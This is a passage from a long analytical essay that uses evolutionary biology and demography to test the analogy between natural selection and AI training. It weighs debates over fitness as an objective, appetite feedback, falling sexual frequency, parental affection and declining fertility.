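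The link has reversed within a generation, and complete birth records for that generation would show the reversal. But the average strength of the drive has fallen by only 0.09 standard deviations after six generations, or 150 to 180 years. A person picked at random from the sixth generation would have a weaker drive than a person picked at random from before the change only about 52.5% of the time. At this rate, the average would take about 67 generations, or about 2,000 years, to fall by one standard deviation.

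The starting slope of +0.2 makes the example clear but is probably unrealistic for a very old drive. A hundred generations at that slope would raise the drive's average strength by six standard deviations. Old drives have more likely settled at a level where both weaker and stronger versions leave fewer offspring, and there the slope is close to zero. A flat slope today therefore does not by itself show that a link has broken. We also need to know, or at least have good reason to infer, how the drive was related to reproduction before.

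Either answer about the drive can go with either answer about the link:

| | Link held | Link broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Drive the same** | People still feel thirst, and those who do not drink still die before they can reproduce | The drive in the example above, six generations after the slope reversed |
| **Drive changed** | Desire halves in a population without contraception, but people who feel more of it still have more children | A new diet dulls appetite, and food is so plentiful that appetite no longer affects who has children |

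According to the argument from evolution, modern humans belong in the upper right-hand cell. Genetic change is slow, which is a reason to expect the upper row but not proof, because the breeder's equation covers only the effects of selection. Nutrition, illness or upbringing can change how strongly people feel something in a single generation. Such a change would appear in the second term of the Price equation.

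### The dispute over counting offspring

Anthropologists argued over a similar distinction long before anyone applied it to AI. In the 1970s and 1980s, many tested Darwinian ideas about human behaviour by comparing how many children people had. Napoleon Chagnon, for instance, reported in 1988 that Yanomamö men in the Amazon who had killed someone had more offspring, on average, than men of similar age who had not. Paul Turke took findings of this kind as evidence that seeking a reputation for fierceness is an adaptation that appears under the right conditions.

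In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, Symons (1990) argued that this method could not identify adaptations. An adaptation is a feature that exists because earlier versions of it helped ancestors to reproduce, which is a separate matter from whether a behaviour is adaptive, meaning that it raises reproduction today. Evidence of adaptation comes mainly from a feature's design. The lens of the eye is plainly built to focus light on the retina, and comparing the family sizes of people with good and bad eyesight would add nothing to the evidence that it is an adaptation, whatever the result.

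Offspring counts can also be misleading evidence about whether a trait is an adaptation. Even if fever helps to fight infection, people with the highest fevers may have fewer children than people who were never infected. Selection can act over evolutionary time on differences too small for any study to detect. A taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it benefits anyone now, so finding that people with a stronger taste for sugar have fewer children would not show otherwise.

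Symons thought modern surroundings were useful for studying drives because they separate a drive from its old effects. Some of the Efe, hunter-gatherers in central Africa, would walk four and a half hours to a village, work two hours for enough tobacco and cannabis to last twelve hours, and walk back the same day. Smoking damaged their health, and heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods. Researchers who expected behaviour to be adaptive had to look for a hidden benefit. Symons expected none, and proposed studying what the drugs do to the brain. He suggested that studying fast food might also reveal more about human appetite than studying the diet of hunter-gatherers.

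Turke defended offspring counts as evidence about the mind. He argued that consciousness evolved to help people imagine how events might turn out in the new social conditions that culture kept creating, and that measuring how adaptive behaviour is would show how well consciousness does this. Symons replied that far too many kinds of mind could produce the same correlation between behaviour and number of offspring. Yanomamö men almost certainly have the same complex psychology as other men, so mechanisms that all men share would have to explain a correlation between killing and family size among them, and the correlation does little to narrow down what those mechanisms are.

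Symons seems right on the question the two men were arguing about. But the fitness link is a separate matter, and Chagnon's figures are evidence about it among the Yanomamö, even if we can learn little from them about how the Yanomamö mind works.

Symons remarks that long and consistent selection for a trait tends to use up the genetic variation in it, bringing its heritability close to zero. The heritability of 0.3 in the worked example therefore makes sense for differences in the strength of a drive that nearly everyone has, but not for having the drive at all. Without heritable variation, even a steep slope would not change the drive.

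Symons also objected to Turke's description of maladaptive modern behaviour as "off track". In his view, people have no fitness-maximising track to leave. A six-fingered hand is off track because human development normally produces five fingers, but maximising fitness is not part of the design in that way, and there was no designer who wanted it.

### Sotala on fitness as a measure

Sotala's essay, *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, makes a related case. It argues that selection favours particular traits at particular times, and that biologists calculate fitness to measure how strongly it does so. In England, for example, pale peppered moths were common until factories blackened some cities. Selection then favoured dark moths there, because birds found them harder to see, and it favoured pale moths again when the air became cleaner.

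Sotala makes the same point with a breeding example. A breeder who likes pale moths has 100 of them: 36 with two copies of a gene variant for paleness, 48 with one copy, and 16 with none. The breeder finds all of the first group pale enough to breed from, three quarters of the second and half of the third. The variant's frequency rises from 0.6 to 0.675. If each breeding moth contributes 100 copies of its genes, the fitness of the pale variant is 45 and that of the dark variant is 32.5. Sotala thinks it would be odd to say that the breeder was aiming at fitness, because the breeder was aiming at paleness. The two fitness values measure how much paleness helped, and the calculation would be the same if birds selected the moths instead.

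Some bacteria show a more complete reversal, in which selection favours a trait at one point in a cycle and opposes the same trait at another. A strain that makes both a toxin and its antidote kills its competitors and spreads. Once every survivor has the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, so bacteria that make only the antidote do better. When no bacteria make the toxin any more, making the antidote wastes energy too. Bacteria that make neither then take over, which leaves the population defenceless against the next strain with a toxin.

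A reader commented on the essay that nature does not choose traits at random. The breeder could have picked a colour at random, and that choice would have determined which moths were fit. In the wild, the environment determines which colour survives and reproduces better. Pale moths become more common when paleness helps them reproduce and less common when it doesn't, so reproduction describes what is being selected better than any list of colours does. The reader conceded that "fitness" is a loose word for the objective but thought the comparison with AI still held.

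The breeding example leaves out a point made in the reply, that all the favoured traits promote reproduction. A biologist can use this to predict which colour will spread next, so reproduction is a constant criterion. That doesn't make it an objective in the sense of a result that the process works towards. Frank's account gives some reason to doubt that it is one, because populations have no fitness values specified in advance, though biologists can work them out afterwards from who left descendants.

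### Whether selection maximises anything

If natural selection had an objective in the stronger sense, it should reliably increase some quantity, and the obvious candidate is average fitness. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, distinguishes the claim that selection pushes average fitness upwards from the claim that populations reach equilibrium where it is highest. Both claims are true in simple models with a single gene, random mating and fitness that does not depend on how common each variant is, but both can fail when those conditions are relaxed. In a two-gene model that P. A. P. Moran published in 1964, average fitness falls even though selection is the only force at work, because offspring get new combinations of their parents' genes, and a variant that helped a parent may do harm in a new combination.

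Fitness can also depend on what other organisms do. Sotala describes a population of bushes in which a few grow trunks and shade their neighbours. The tall plants spread until they all shade one another. Each then has less energy for fruit than the bushes had, so average fitness is lower than at the start, but any plant that went back to being a bush would do even worse. Each plant is as fit as it can be given the others, which is a third kind of maximisation in Birch's list and applies to individuals rather than averages. This kind has exceptions too. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria and two copies cause severe anaemia, so selection can keep the gene in a population where some people inevitably have the disease. Birch concludes that it may be a mistake to look for one principle that covers every case, and he recommends showing that selection had a maximising effect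 on particular traits under particular conditions.

The word "fitness" also covers several quantities, and the behaviour that maximises one may not maximise another. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, simulated an annual plant whose seeds either germinate or wait in the soil. In 95% of years the seedlings reproduce, and in the rest they all fail. In empty ground, a lineage grows fastest in the long run if about 80% of its seeds germinate each year. But a new lineage is most likely to escape early extinction if a much smaller share germinates, because more of its seeds are then safe underground in a bad year. Smith and colleagues do not claim that selection maximises fitness under any of its definitions.

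Most of this need not undermine the argument from evolution. Its first step was only that selection kept variants that raised inclusive fitness, and a process can do that without maximising anything. The later step, that following the drives "stopped serving fitness", is more difficult because whether it is true depends on what one measures.

### Human numbers and gene frequencies

Jacob Cannell used population to measure how far humans have departed from natural selection's objective. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he answered Soares's analogy by arguing that evolution produced one of the greatest successes on record. Measured by the number of copies of their genes, humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. Failure would have been a species that became intelligent and then stopped reproducing, and Cannell pointed out that archaeologists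 have found no ruined cities from an earlier intelligent species. He thought it irrelevant that humans do not pursue fitness consciously, since a brain that did nothing else would probably have been a bad design.

The missing ruins are weak evidence because, as Cannell acknowledged, no one would be here to discuss the matter if our own lineage had failed in this way. Another participant added that intelligence may be rare, in which case there have been too few attempts to judge how often they fail. The argument from the size of the human population is harder to answer.

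The commenter TekhneMakre objected that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their alternatives, not large numbers. Suppose that carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than other members of their species, but every copy of A slightly reduces everyone's reproduction. Gene B slightly reduces its carriers' reproduction relative to others but increases everyone's. B disappears and A spreads until every member of the species has it, even if the species then dies out.

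Some invented numbers show how this can happen. In a species that reproduces asexually, individuals leave 1.2 offspring each before A appears. Carriers always leave 5% more offspring than non-carriers, so A keeps spreading until every individual has it. But as A spreads, the number of offspring falls for carriers and non-carriers alike, by 30% once all of them carry it. Each individual then leaves 1.2 × 0.7 × 1.05 offspring, or about 0.88, and the population shrinks by about 12% per generation.

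Cannell replied that this standard gives absurd results, since it would give the highest score to a gene that reached every member of its species while cutting the population from a million to ten. He also argued that competition between groups works against such genes. TekhneMakre accepted that selection between groups occurs, but held that the great majority of the selection that shaped humans was between genes within the species. In TekhneMakre's view, a large population was an extreme result of that process, and one should not decide afterwards that it had been the aim.

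TekhneMakre is right about the mechanism, since the selection term in the Price equation contains changes in shares and nothing about total numbers. But relative frequency cannot show whether humans as a whole have succeeded or failed either, because average relative fitness is 1 by definition in every population, including one on its way to extinction. Relative frequency can show that one drive or gene is gaining on another.

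In a later dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TekhneMakre and Cannell therefore argued mostly about individuals. TekhneMakre observed that few men are keen to donate sperm, and that many people who could raise children take care not to have any. Cannell replied that individual failure is normal, since only a small fraction of animals reproduce in many species, and evolution works by letting most variants fail. TekhneMakre thought the reason for the failure mattered, because an animal that dies young was not able to reproduce, whereas many people could obviously have had more children if they had tried. Symons had likewise observed in 1990 that most people choose to have far fewer children than they could, and that they know this because they can see that some couples much like themselves have very large families.

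TekhneMakre eventually gave up the phrase "misaligned with evolution", reasoning that evolution does not plan and has no view about which futures are good. He proposed "selection-misalignment" instead, for cases where a process selects strongly for one thing and produces an agent that tries to achieve another. This definition does not require evolution to have an objective. It also does not require the fitness link to have broken, and neither does step 2 of the argument from evolution.

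Much of the disagreement disappears once each side's measure is stated. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* separates two of them by what they predict. Absolute fitness predicts whether a type will grow or shrink in number, which matters for extinction, while relative fitness predicts which type will displace another. Imagine a modern country where people with strong desire average 1.65 children and people with weak desire average 1.35, in groups of equal size. Four measures give four verdicts:

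| Measure | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of the species | Humans with other great apes | Very great success |
| Absolute fitness | Births with the roughly 2.1 per woman needed to replace the population | Decline, at an average of 1.5 |
| Relative fitness | People with strong desire with people with weak desire | The link holds, since strong desire still brings 22% more children |
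| Individual potential | Each person's children with the number they could have had | Nearly everyone falls short |

Cannell relies on the first row and TekhneMakre mainly on the last. A claim that contraception broke the link between desire and reproduction belongs in the third row. The last row is the hardest to measure because it depends on what people could have done, and because more births do not always mean more surviving descendants.

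Even a perfect record of births would not settle whether natural selection's objective is specific to DNA. Byrnes, who took part in the first discussion, noted that human evolution so far fits equally well with a search for genes that make many copies of themselves in DNA and a search for genes that make many copies in any medium that does the same job. If people one day copied themselves into computers and abandoned their bodies, the outcome would be a great success under the second description but a total failure under the first.

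## Whether hunger, sexual desire and affection stayed the same

Whether a drive has persisted depends on four things that could each change separately: its inherited mechanism, such as the hormones and brain circuits that produce hunger; its strength; its triggers; and the behaviour it leads to. Someone who moves from a fishing village to a flat above a bakery keeps the same mechanism but meets new triggers and probably eats differently.

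The claim that a drive has stayed the same is mainly about its mechanism and strength. Behaviour is much easier to measure than either, so many reports that a drive has weakened actually show that people are acting on it less often.

### Evidence about ancestral drives

Nobody measured people's drives 50,000 years ago, so researchers have to infer them. Living foragers get their food in roughly the way everyone's ancestors did, so a drive they share with city-dwellers probably existed before farming. But foragers are modern people, and many deal regularly with farmers. The Efe whom Symons described walked for hours to a village to earn tobacco. Foragers today also tend to live on land that farmers didn't want, so their hunger may reflect that land rather than ancestral life in general.

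Written records cover only about the last 5,000 years, and for most of that time very few people could write. A letter or poem can show that its author felt love or jealousy, but not whether the feeling was stronger or weaker than it is in people today.

Comparison across cultures reaches further back. If a drive appears in populations whose ancestors separated tens of thousands of years ago, the simplest explanation is that their common ancestors had it. Comparison with other species extends this reasoning back millions of years. These comparisons work well for identifying mechanisms but badly for measuring their strength, since two populations could both feel hunger but differ in how strongly they feel it. Schools, films and phones have also made modern populations more alike, so a similarity between them may be recent.

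Researchers can read DNA from ancient skeletons, which could in principle show directly whether these drives changed. Some human traits did change after farming began, such as the ability to digest milk in adulthood, which spread among herding peoples within the last 10,000 years. Drives are harder to trace, because a trait like appetite depends on many genetic variants, most with tiny effects, and researchers estimate those effects from people living today in modern surroundings.

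The slowness of genetic change is a good reason to think drives stayed the same over the last three centuries, but a poor reason to think they did over the last 10,000 years. In the earlier worked example, a slope of −0.05 lowered a drive by one standard deviation in about 2,000 years. If that slope had continued for the 10,000 years since farming began, it would have lowered the drive by five standard deviations, though selection has probably not pushed any drive in one direction for that long.

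### Hunger as feedback control

Appetite works partly like a thermostat for body fat. Fat releases leptin, a hormone that reduces food intake. When a person loses fat, leptin falls and appetite rises, which tends to restore the fat. The review *How Micronutrient Status May Affect Eating Behavior* says it is generally accepted that this kind of feedback operates over months or longer. Pregnancy and very hard physical work raise appetite, which usually falls again afterwards. The review adds that feedback alone cannot predict how hungry a person will be on a given occasion.

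Leptin does the same job in mice. Without it, mice overeat and become extremely fat, and so do the few children born unable to make it. Leptin injections reduce appetite in both. People share this mechanism with mice, so it is far older than farming or the human species.

Body weight may have no preset target like the temperature set on a thermostat. *Rules for body fat interventions based on an operating point mechanism* instead describes two relationships: how much fat a body ends up with at each level of food intake, and how much it eats at each level of fat when food is freely available. Weight settles where the two agree. If cheap, tasty food makes people eat more at every level of fat, they will settle at a higher weight even though the feedback still works. The spread of obesity therefore doesn't prove that the feedback has broken down.

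Measuring the strength of the feedback is difficult because people on a diet are trying to eat less than they want. Polidori, Sanghvi and colleagues (2016), in *How Strongly Does Appetite Counter Weight Loss?*, avoided this problem by using data from a year-long trial of canagliflozin, a diabetes drug that makes the body lose sugar in urine. Patients who take it lose weight without being directly aware of the missing energy. According to NIDDK, the American research institute for diabetes and digestive disease, 153 people took the drug and 89 took a placebo. The researchers calculated how much weight each patient should have lost from the missing sugar alone. Patients lost less than that, and the researchers used the shortfall to work out how much more they had begun to eat.

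People ate about 100 kilocalories more a day for every kilogram they lost. Someone five kilograms lighter would eat about 500 kilocalories a day more than before, which is a fair-sized meal. Weight loss slowed after about six months, and the placebo group showed no such change. *Dietary and Behavioral Strategies for Weight Loss and Weight Loss Maintenance* reports that ghrelin, a hormone that promotes hunger, rose by 23% in people who had lost about 13% of their weight. It was still 16% above its starting level after they had kept the weight off for a year.

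This is strong evidence that modern bodies defend their energy stores, even in people who have no reason to fear famine. The figure of 100 is less certain than the response, because it depends on a mathematical model of metabolism rather than a record of meals. In a 12-week trial of dapagliflozin, a drug of the same kind, patients lost weight without eating more to compensate. No one has a comparable figure for foragers of the distant past.

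### What appetite-suppressing drugs show

Semaglutide imitates GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal and that reduces appetite. Tirzepatide imitates GLP-1 and a second gut hormone. Hall (2023), in *Physiology of the Weight Loss Plateau*, asked why people on these drugs go on losing weight for so much longer than people on diets. His model describes the change in daily food intake, $\Delta I$, as

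$$\Delta I = -P - k\,\Delta W$$

where $P$ is the steady push of the treatment towards eating less, $\Delta W$ is the change in weight, and $k$ is the strength of the appetite feedback. Because $\Delta W$ is negative when weight falls, the last term adds to intake as a person gets thinner. Without treatment, Hall puts $k$ at 95 kilocalories a day per kilogram. He then looked for the values of $P$ and $k$ that best reproduced the average weight curves from published trials.

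| Treatment | Push $P$ (kcal/day) | Feedback $k$ (kcal/day per kg) | Time to plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dieting | 830 | 82 | About 12 months |
| Semaglutide | 1,300 | 49 | About 24 months |
| Tirzepatide | 1,560 | 48 | About 24 months |
| Gastric bypass surgery | 3,600 | 58 | About 24 months |

Dieting barely changes the feedback that increases appetite as weight falls, so dieters make the same effort against a growing appetite until the two balance. The drugs roughly halve this feedback. The body uses about 25 kilocalories a day less for each kilogram it loses, and weight stops falling when intake matches use. This happens at a loss of roughly $P/(k+25)$ kilograms, where $P$ is the initial cut in intake in kilocalories a day and $k$ is how much appetite rises, in kilocalories a day, for each kilogram lost. For semaglutide, the loss is 1,300/74, or about 17.6 kilograms. With the feedback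 at its normal strength, the same initial cut would produce a loss of only about 10.8 kilograms.

Hall calls these results preliminary. He inferred $k$ from weight curves, had no measurements of food intake on the drugs to check it against, and found that the model predicted much lower body fat on semaglutide than the trial recorded. Even so, the drugs add to the evidence that the inherited mechanism is intact, because they could not suppress appetite unless people still had working receptors for the hormones they imitate. They also show that the mechanism's strength can change a great deal in one person within months, without any genetic change.

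### Falling sexual frequency

Most of the evidence that people cite about sexual desire measures how often people have sex, which is falling in many countries. The best British figures come from the National Surveys of Sexual Attitudes and Lifestyles (Natsal), which began in 1990. For the fourth survey, researchers questioned around 6,700 people between September 2022 and January 2024, according to the Science Media Centre's *The sex lives of people in Britain*. *Major shifts in sex lives of people in Britain* (2026), from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, one of the institutions responsible for the survey, reports that adults under 45 had sex twice a month on average, down from four times a month in 1990. One in three people aged 16 to 24 had never had sex, up from about one in five.

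Weekly sex has also become less common in the United States. The Institute for Family Studies, a research group, analysed the national General Social Survey and found that 55% of adults aged 18 to 64 had sex weekly in 1990, compared with 37% in 2024. *Trends in Frequency of Sexual Activity and Number of Sexual Partners* reports that the share among men aged 18 to 44 fell from 60.4% in 2000–2002 to 46.7% in 2016–2018. *Historical Trends in Sexual Activity and Sexual Health in France (1992–2023)* cites similar declines in Finland, Germany, Japan and Australia, although some are among young people and others among couples.

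These figures are weak evidence about desire, because sex usually also requires a willing partner, some privacy and free time. The Institute for Family Studies notes that the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 living with a partner fell from 42% to 32% between 2014 and 2024. Suppose young people who live with a partner have sex six times a month and the rest twice. The average would fall 11%, from 3.7 times a month to 3.3, even if nobody's desire had changed. Young adults also spent less time with friends, down from 12.8 hours a week in 2010 to just over 5 in 2024, and people who go out less meet fewer partners.

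The frequency of sex can also overstate desire when one partner goes along with it for the other's sake. *We're Less Horny Than Ever. That Might be a Good Thing* (Haslett, 2026) reports that Kaye Wellings, a co-founder of Natsal, thinks women have become less willing to do this. If Wellings is right, part of the fall in frequency brings women's behaviour closer to their desires. The surveys cannot test this, and Wendy Macdowall, another of the researchers, thinks several causes are probably at work. *Scientists have been studying Britons' sex lives for more than 30 years* (Willmoth, 2026) quotes her on other changes among young adults over the same period, including worse mental health, less drinking and more living with parents. Poor mental health could well reduce desire itself, while living with parents mostly reduces opportunities for sex.

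Sexual interest also has other outlets. In the newest survey, half of young women and almost nine in ten young men had watched pornography in the past year. This suggests that desire has not generally disappeared among the young, though it doesn't show how strong their desire is. The researchers do not know whether watching pornography makes people have less sex.

### Measures of desire itself

One question in the surveys comes closer to measuring desire. *Changes in, and factors associated with, frequency of sex in Britain* (Wellings, Palmer and colleagues, 2019) compared people aged 16 to 44 in the surveys completed in 2001 and 2012. Interviewers asked those with a partner in the past year whether they would prefer sex more often, less often or about as often as now.

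| | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Women who had sex ten or more times in the past month | 20.6% | 13.2% |
| Women who would prefer sex more often | 39.1% | 50.6% |
| Men who had sex ten or more times in the past month | 20.2% | 14.4% |
| Men who would prefer sex more often | 51.2% | 64.3% |

People were having less sex, while the share who wanted more of it rose by more than ten percentage points. If the only change had been a loss of desire, we would expect that share to fall, or at least to rise less.

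The question measures the gap between how much sex people want and how much they have, so the answers don't establish that desire stayed constant. For example, a man might want sex eight times a month and have it seven times. Ten years later, a similar man might want it six times and have it three. The second man's desire is weaker, yet he is more likely to tell an interviewer that he would like sex more often. The figures show that frequency fell further than desire among people with partners, but they exclude everyone who had no partner that year.

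Between 2001 and 2012 the decline was steepest among people over 25 and among those who were married or living with a partner. Among single men, 47.1% had had no sex in the past month in both surveys. A general weakening of desire would probably have affected single people as well. Wellings and colleagues found that the share of people who had never had sex stayed fairly stable over that period, but according to the analysis of the latest survey, an increase in that share explains much of the more recent decline. The two declines may well have different causes, since the earlier one was mostly among couples and the later one mostly among the young.

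Psychologists also measure desire directly with questionnaires. *Characteristics of Young People Reporting a Low Sexual Desire in Switzerland* defines desire as interest in sexual activities rather than the activities themselves, and gives a fall in desire as one possible reason why young people have less sex. *What factors are associated with reporting lacking interest in sex* reports that, in a survey completed in 2012, lacking interest for at least three months was the most common sexual difficulty in both sexes, and twice as common in women as in men. The rate was much lower when researchers counted only people who had lacked interest for at least six months and very often or always. Reported rates of low desire can therefore change because the definition changed, even if desire itself did not.

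Sexual desire also varies with age. *Age Effects on Women's and Men's Dyadic and Solitary Sexual Desire* found that women's desire for sex with a partner increased with age until the mid-twenties and was then about level until the mid-forties. The effects were small, and the results fit earlier findings that the clearest declines begin at about 60. Studies like these compare people at one moment, so they show how desire varies within a population. To learn whether it has weakened over time, researchers would have to ask successive generations the same questions at the same ages, and even then they could go back only a few decades.

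### Love for partners and children

Sexual desire and love for a partner may be separate drives. *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives*, a questionnaire study, treats lust, love and the wish to attract partners as different motives. The statements that best identified love, such as "I am happiest when I am with a person I love", had little to do with sex. A couple could thus have sex less often without loving each other less, which is another reason not to infer much from how often people have sex.

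Psychologists have asked about affection in many countries. Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Family Matters*, surveyed people in 27 societies, who rated caring for family and keeping a partner as more important than finding a new partner. Pick and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves*, covered seven motives: caring for kin, keeping a mate, finding a mate, self-protection, avoiding disease, belonging and status.

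Agreement across so many societies is some evidence that these motives do not depend on one culture. But the surveys rest on the assumption that the motives evolved and do not test it. People may also exaggerate how much they care about their families, because others judge them by it. *What Motives Do People Most Want to Know About* found that most people, when they meet someone, give high priority to learning about that person's motives to care for kin. Everyone surveyed was alive in the twenty-first century, so the surveys cannot show whether affection was stronger or weaker in earlier times.

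Historians have argued about whether parents' affection for their children stayed the same. In *Centuries of Childhood* (1960), Philippe Ariès claimed that medieval Europeans had no idea of childhood as a distinct stage of life, and that parents who expected to lose several children avoided becoming too attached to them while they were small. Some later historians went further and described most parents before the eighteenth century as indifferent. Linda Pollock disputed this in *Forgotten Children* (1983), after reading hundreds of British and American diaries and autobiographies from 1500 to 1900. The parents in them worried when a child was ill and grieved when one died, and Pollock found far more continuity than change.

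Pollock has the better evidence about feeling, since diaries record it more directly than the paintings Ariès used for much of his case. But diarists were literate and mostly well off, and the poor parents who left babies at foundling hospitals wrote very little about how they felt. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Ariès distinguished having an idea of childhood from being fond of children. Infanticide and neglect, which Sotala cites as old limits on family size, do not show that parental love was missing, because the strength of that drive may depend on circumstances, such as whether the parents can feed another child.

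What parents do for their children has changed a great deal, even recently. Dotti Sani and Treas (2016) compared time diaries from eleven Western countries and found that mothers' average time on childcare rose from 54 minutes a day in 1965 to 104 in 2012, while fathers' rose from 16 minutes to 59. Few people would conclude that parents' love grew in proportion, since working hours, household machines and ideas about good parenting also changed in those years. Similarly, a fall in sexual activity does not by itself show that desire has fallen.

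### The wish for a baby as a separate drive

Wanting to have a child is different from loving one who already exists. If people want babies as well as sex, selection gave them at least one motive aimed fairly directly at reproduction, as Sotala supposed. In *Emotional Regulation of Fertility Decision Making*, Brase and Brase (2012) studied what people call "baby fever", a visceral physical and emotional desire to have a baby, which psychologists had not investigated empirically before.

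Brase and Brase considered three explanations for why people want babies. Their society might teach them, particularly women, that they should. The wish might instead be a by-product of nurturance, the urge to look after small and helpless creatures, so that seeing somebody else's baby makes a person want one. Or it might be an adaptation, an emotional signal that this could be a good time to have a child.

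Brase and Brase measured the wish for a baby by asking people whether they agreed with 24 statements about babies. They found the wish in both sexes, but more strongly in women. According to a summary by GoodTherapy, a mental health website, it was quite different from the desire for sex in both sexes. Gary Brase told Live Science that women feel it less often as they get older and as they have children, whereas in men it tends to become more frequent with age. The decline after births looks a little like the way a meal reduces hunger, but parents also have practical reasons, such as tiredness, for not wanting another child.

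These results are evidence that the wish for a baby is distinct from sexual desire in modern people. They are weaker evidence that it is an old drive with its own inherited mechanism, since two questionnaire scores can differ without coming from separate mechanisms. Before reliable contraception, sexual desire would have led to many births even without a wish for a baby, and nurturance would have helped keep the babies alive. Selection could still have favoured a separate wish if people had some control over when they conceived, for instance through abstinence. Nobody has measured the wish in enough foraging societies to say how common it was.

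Willmoth reports that in the newest British survey, the share of women who did not want children had risen from 8% to 17% over about a decade, which is much too fast for genetic change. The figure measures intentions, which depend partly on money, work, health and the lack of a suitable partner, and a woman can decide against children while sometimes longing for a baby. But the longing itself may have weakened too. One hypothesis is that the example of friends and the support of relatives help to trigger it. If so, women who see few babies and live far from their families would feel it less, even with the same inherited mechanism.

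### Where "unchanged" is too strong

The case for a drive having stayed the same is strongest for hunger. Its mechanism is older than humans, and it still rises strongly when people lose weight, even if they are surrounded by food. Its triggers have changed, since a person in a city sees and smells ready-to-eat food many times a day. GLP-1 drugs also weaken hunger in the people who take them. For everyone else, it is reasonable to say that hunger works as it did before farming, but nobody measured how strong it was then.

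Sexual desire has probably kept its basic mechanism, because humans share sex hormones and much of the relevant brain anatomy with other mammals. Its triggers have certainly changed, since anyone with a phone can now see naked images of more strangers than a forager would have met in a lifetime. The surveys give no good reason to think that desire has collapsed in recent decades, but they don't rule out a moderate decline, particularly among young people since about 2012. Nobody has tracked desire itself for long enough to say that it is unchanged.

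Affection for partners and children appears in every well-studied society and in European and American diaries from several centuries, so a recent origin is very unlikely. Only the capacity for affection can be called unchanged, because how people express it varies greatly with wealth, custom and a child's chance of survival. The wish for a baby is the least certain case. Modern people do feel it, separately from sexual desire, but no one knows whether their distant ancestors felt it in the same form.

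## How the drives' effect on reproduction changed

Hunger, desire and affection have mostly persisted, but their effect on reproduction may have changed. People in rich countries have far fewer children than their great-grandparents did, but births can fall across a population without changing how much these drives help some people have more children than others.

### How far births have fallen

Demographers usually measure births with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life if birth rates at each age stayed as they were in a given year. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) put the world average at about 5 in 1950 and a little above 2 today. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) lists other estimates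 of 2.2 and 2.29.

Global fertility may already be below the replacement level, which is about 2.1 births per woman in rich countries. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick put the worldwide replacement level at about 2.20, because more children die in poor countries. They conclude that global fertility probably fell below that level in 2026, about two decades earlier than in the UN's central projection.

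Fertility has fallen much lower in many countries. The Brussels Times' *EU fertility falls to historic low, exposing decades-long population challenge* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 for the European Union in 2024, the lowest since the series began in 2001. Japan's rate was 1.14 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Japan births, fertility rate hit record lows in 2025*. Aris gives 0.87 for Singapore in 2025 and around 0.8 for South Korea.

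Birth rates for a single year exaggerate the fall in fertility when women are postponing births. The U.S. birth rate has reached a record low, but Mann (2026) reports in *U.S. birth rate drops to record low* that it is rising among women over 30, so some births may only have been delayed. Geruso and Spears address this by counting how many children each generation of women has had by the end of its fertile years. Those numbers have also fallen, partly because more women remain childless and partly because mothers have fewer children. They have not recovered in any place where they have fallen to a low level.

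### Average births and differences between people

In the United States, births fell while the relation between religion and births hardly changed. *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, 2022) compared women born in the 1940s with women born in the 1970s. Completed family size fell by about 20% both among women who attended religious services and among those who did not, and religious women had more children in both cohorts.

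In Estonia, the relation between men's education and their number of children changed while births were rising. Meitern and Hõrak (2025), in *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*, used the population register to count the children of people born between 1925 and 1977. The average rose from about 1.6 for people born in 1927 to nearly 2 for those born in 1958 and 1959. Among men born up to 1947, education made little difference to the number of children. From the 1950 generation onwards, men with only primary schooling had fewer children than other men. Women with only primary schooling had the most children throughout, and those born in 1959 had nearly one more child than graduates.

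The register is less reliable for men, because it identifies a father only if the mother names him. Meitern and Hõrak suspect that most of the unnamed fathers are poorly educated, so omitting them would exaggerate the advantage of educated men.

The evidence about drives has to come from the steps between a feeling and a surviving child, because education and religion are not drives and no population register records how strongly people feel hunger or desire.

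### Sex, food and affection

Sexual desire leads to sex, which sometimes leads to conception. Contraception makes sex less likely to lead to conception. Even without contraception, having sex twice as often did not double the number of children, because a woman who is pregnant or breastfeeding intensively is unlikely to conceive however often she has sex. In a settled marriage, desire well above the average probably added few births. It may have had more effect on how early people began having sex, and with whom.

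Women who have their first child later still tend to have fewer children. Meitern and Hõrak estimated selection gradients for a mother's age at her first birth. Among women with primary schooling the gradient was −0.30, meaning that a first birth one standard deviation later was associated with a drop in lifetime births of about 30% of the average. Among graduates it was −0.14. Kohler and Rodgers (2003), in *Education, Fertility, and Heritability*, point out that early sexual activity predicts early births and is related to hormone levels and body fat, which genes strongly influence. Sexual desire that leads to early sex could therefore still lead women to have more children, particularly those with little schooling.

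Contraception also fails, and many people do not use it. Bearak and colleagues (2020) estimated that nearly half of all pregnancies worldwide were unintended, and that about six in ten of these ended in abortion. Sexual desire therefore still leads to many millions of births a year among people who did not want a child at the time, though the link between desire and births is much weaker than it was.

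Food used to affect reproduction mainly by keeping people alive. Hungry parents lost more children, and women close to starvation stopped ovulating. *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* describes a collection of about 15,000 English wills from the sixteenth to the twentieth century, in which the richest men left nearly twice as many offspring as the poorest. One likely reason is higher child mortality among the poor, and rich men probably also found wives more easily.

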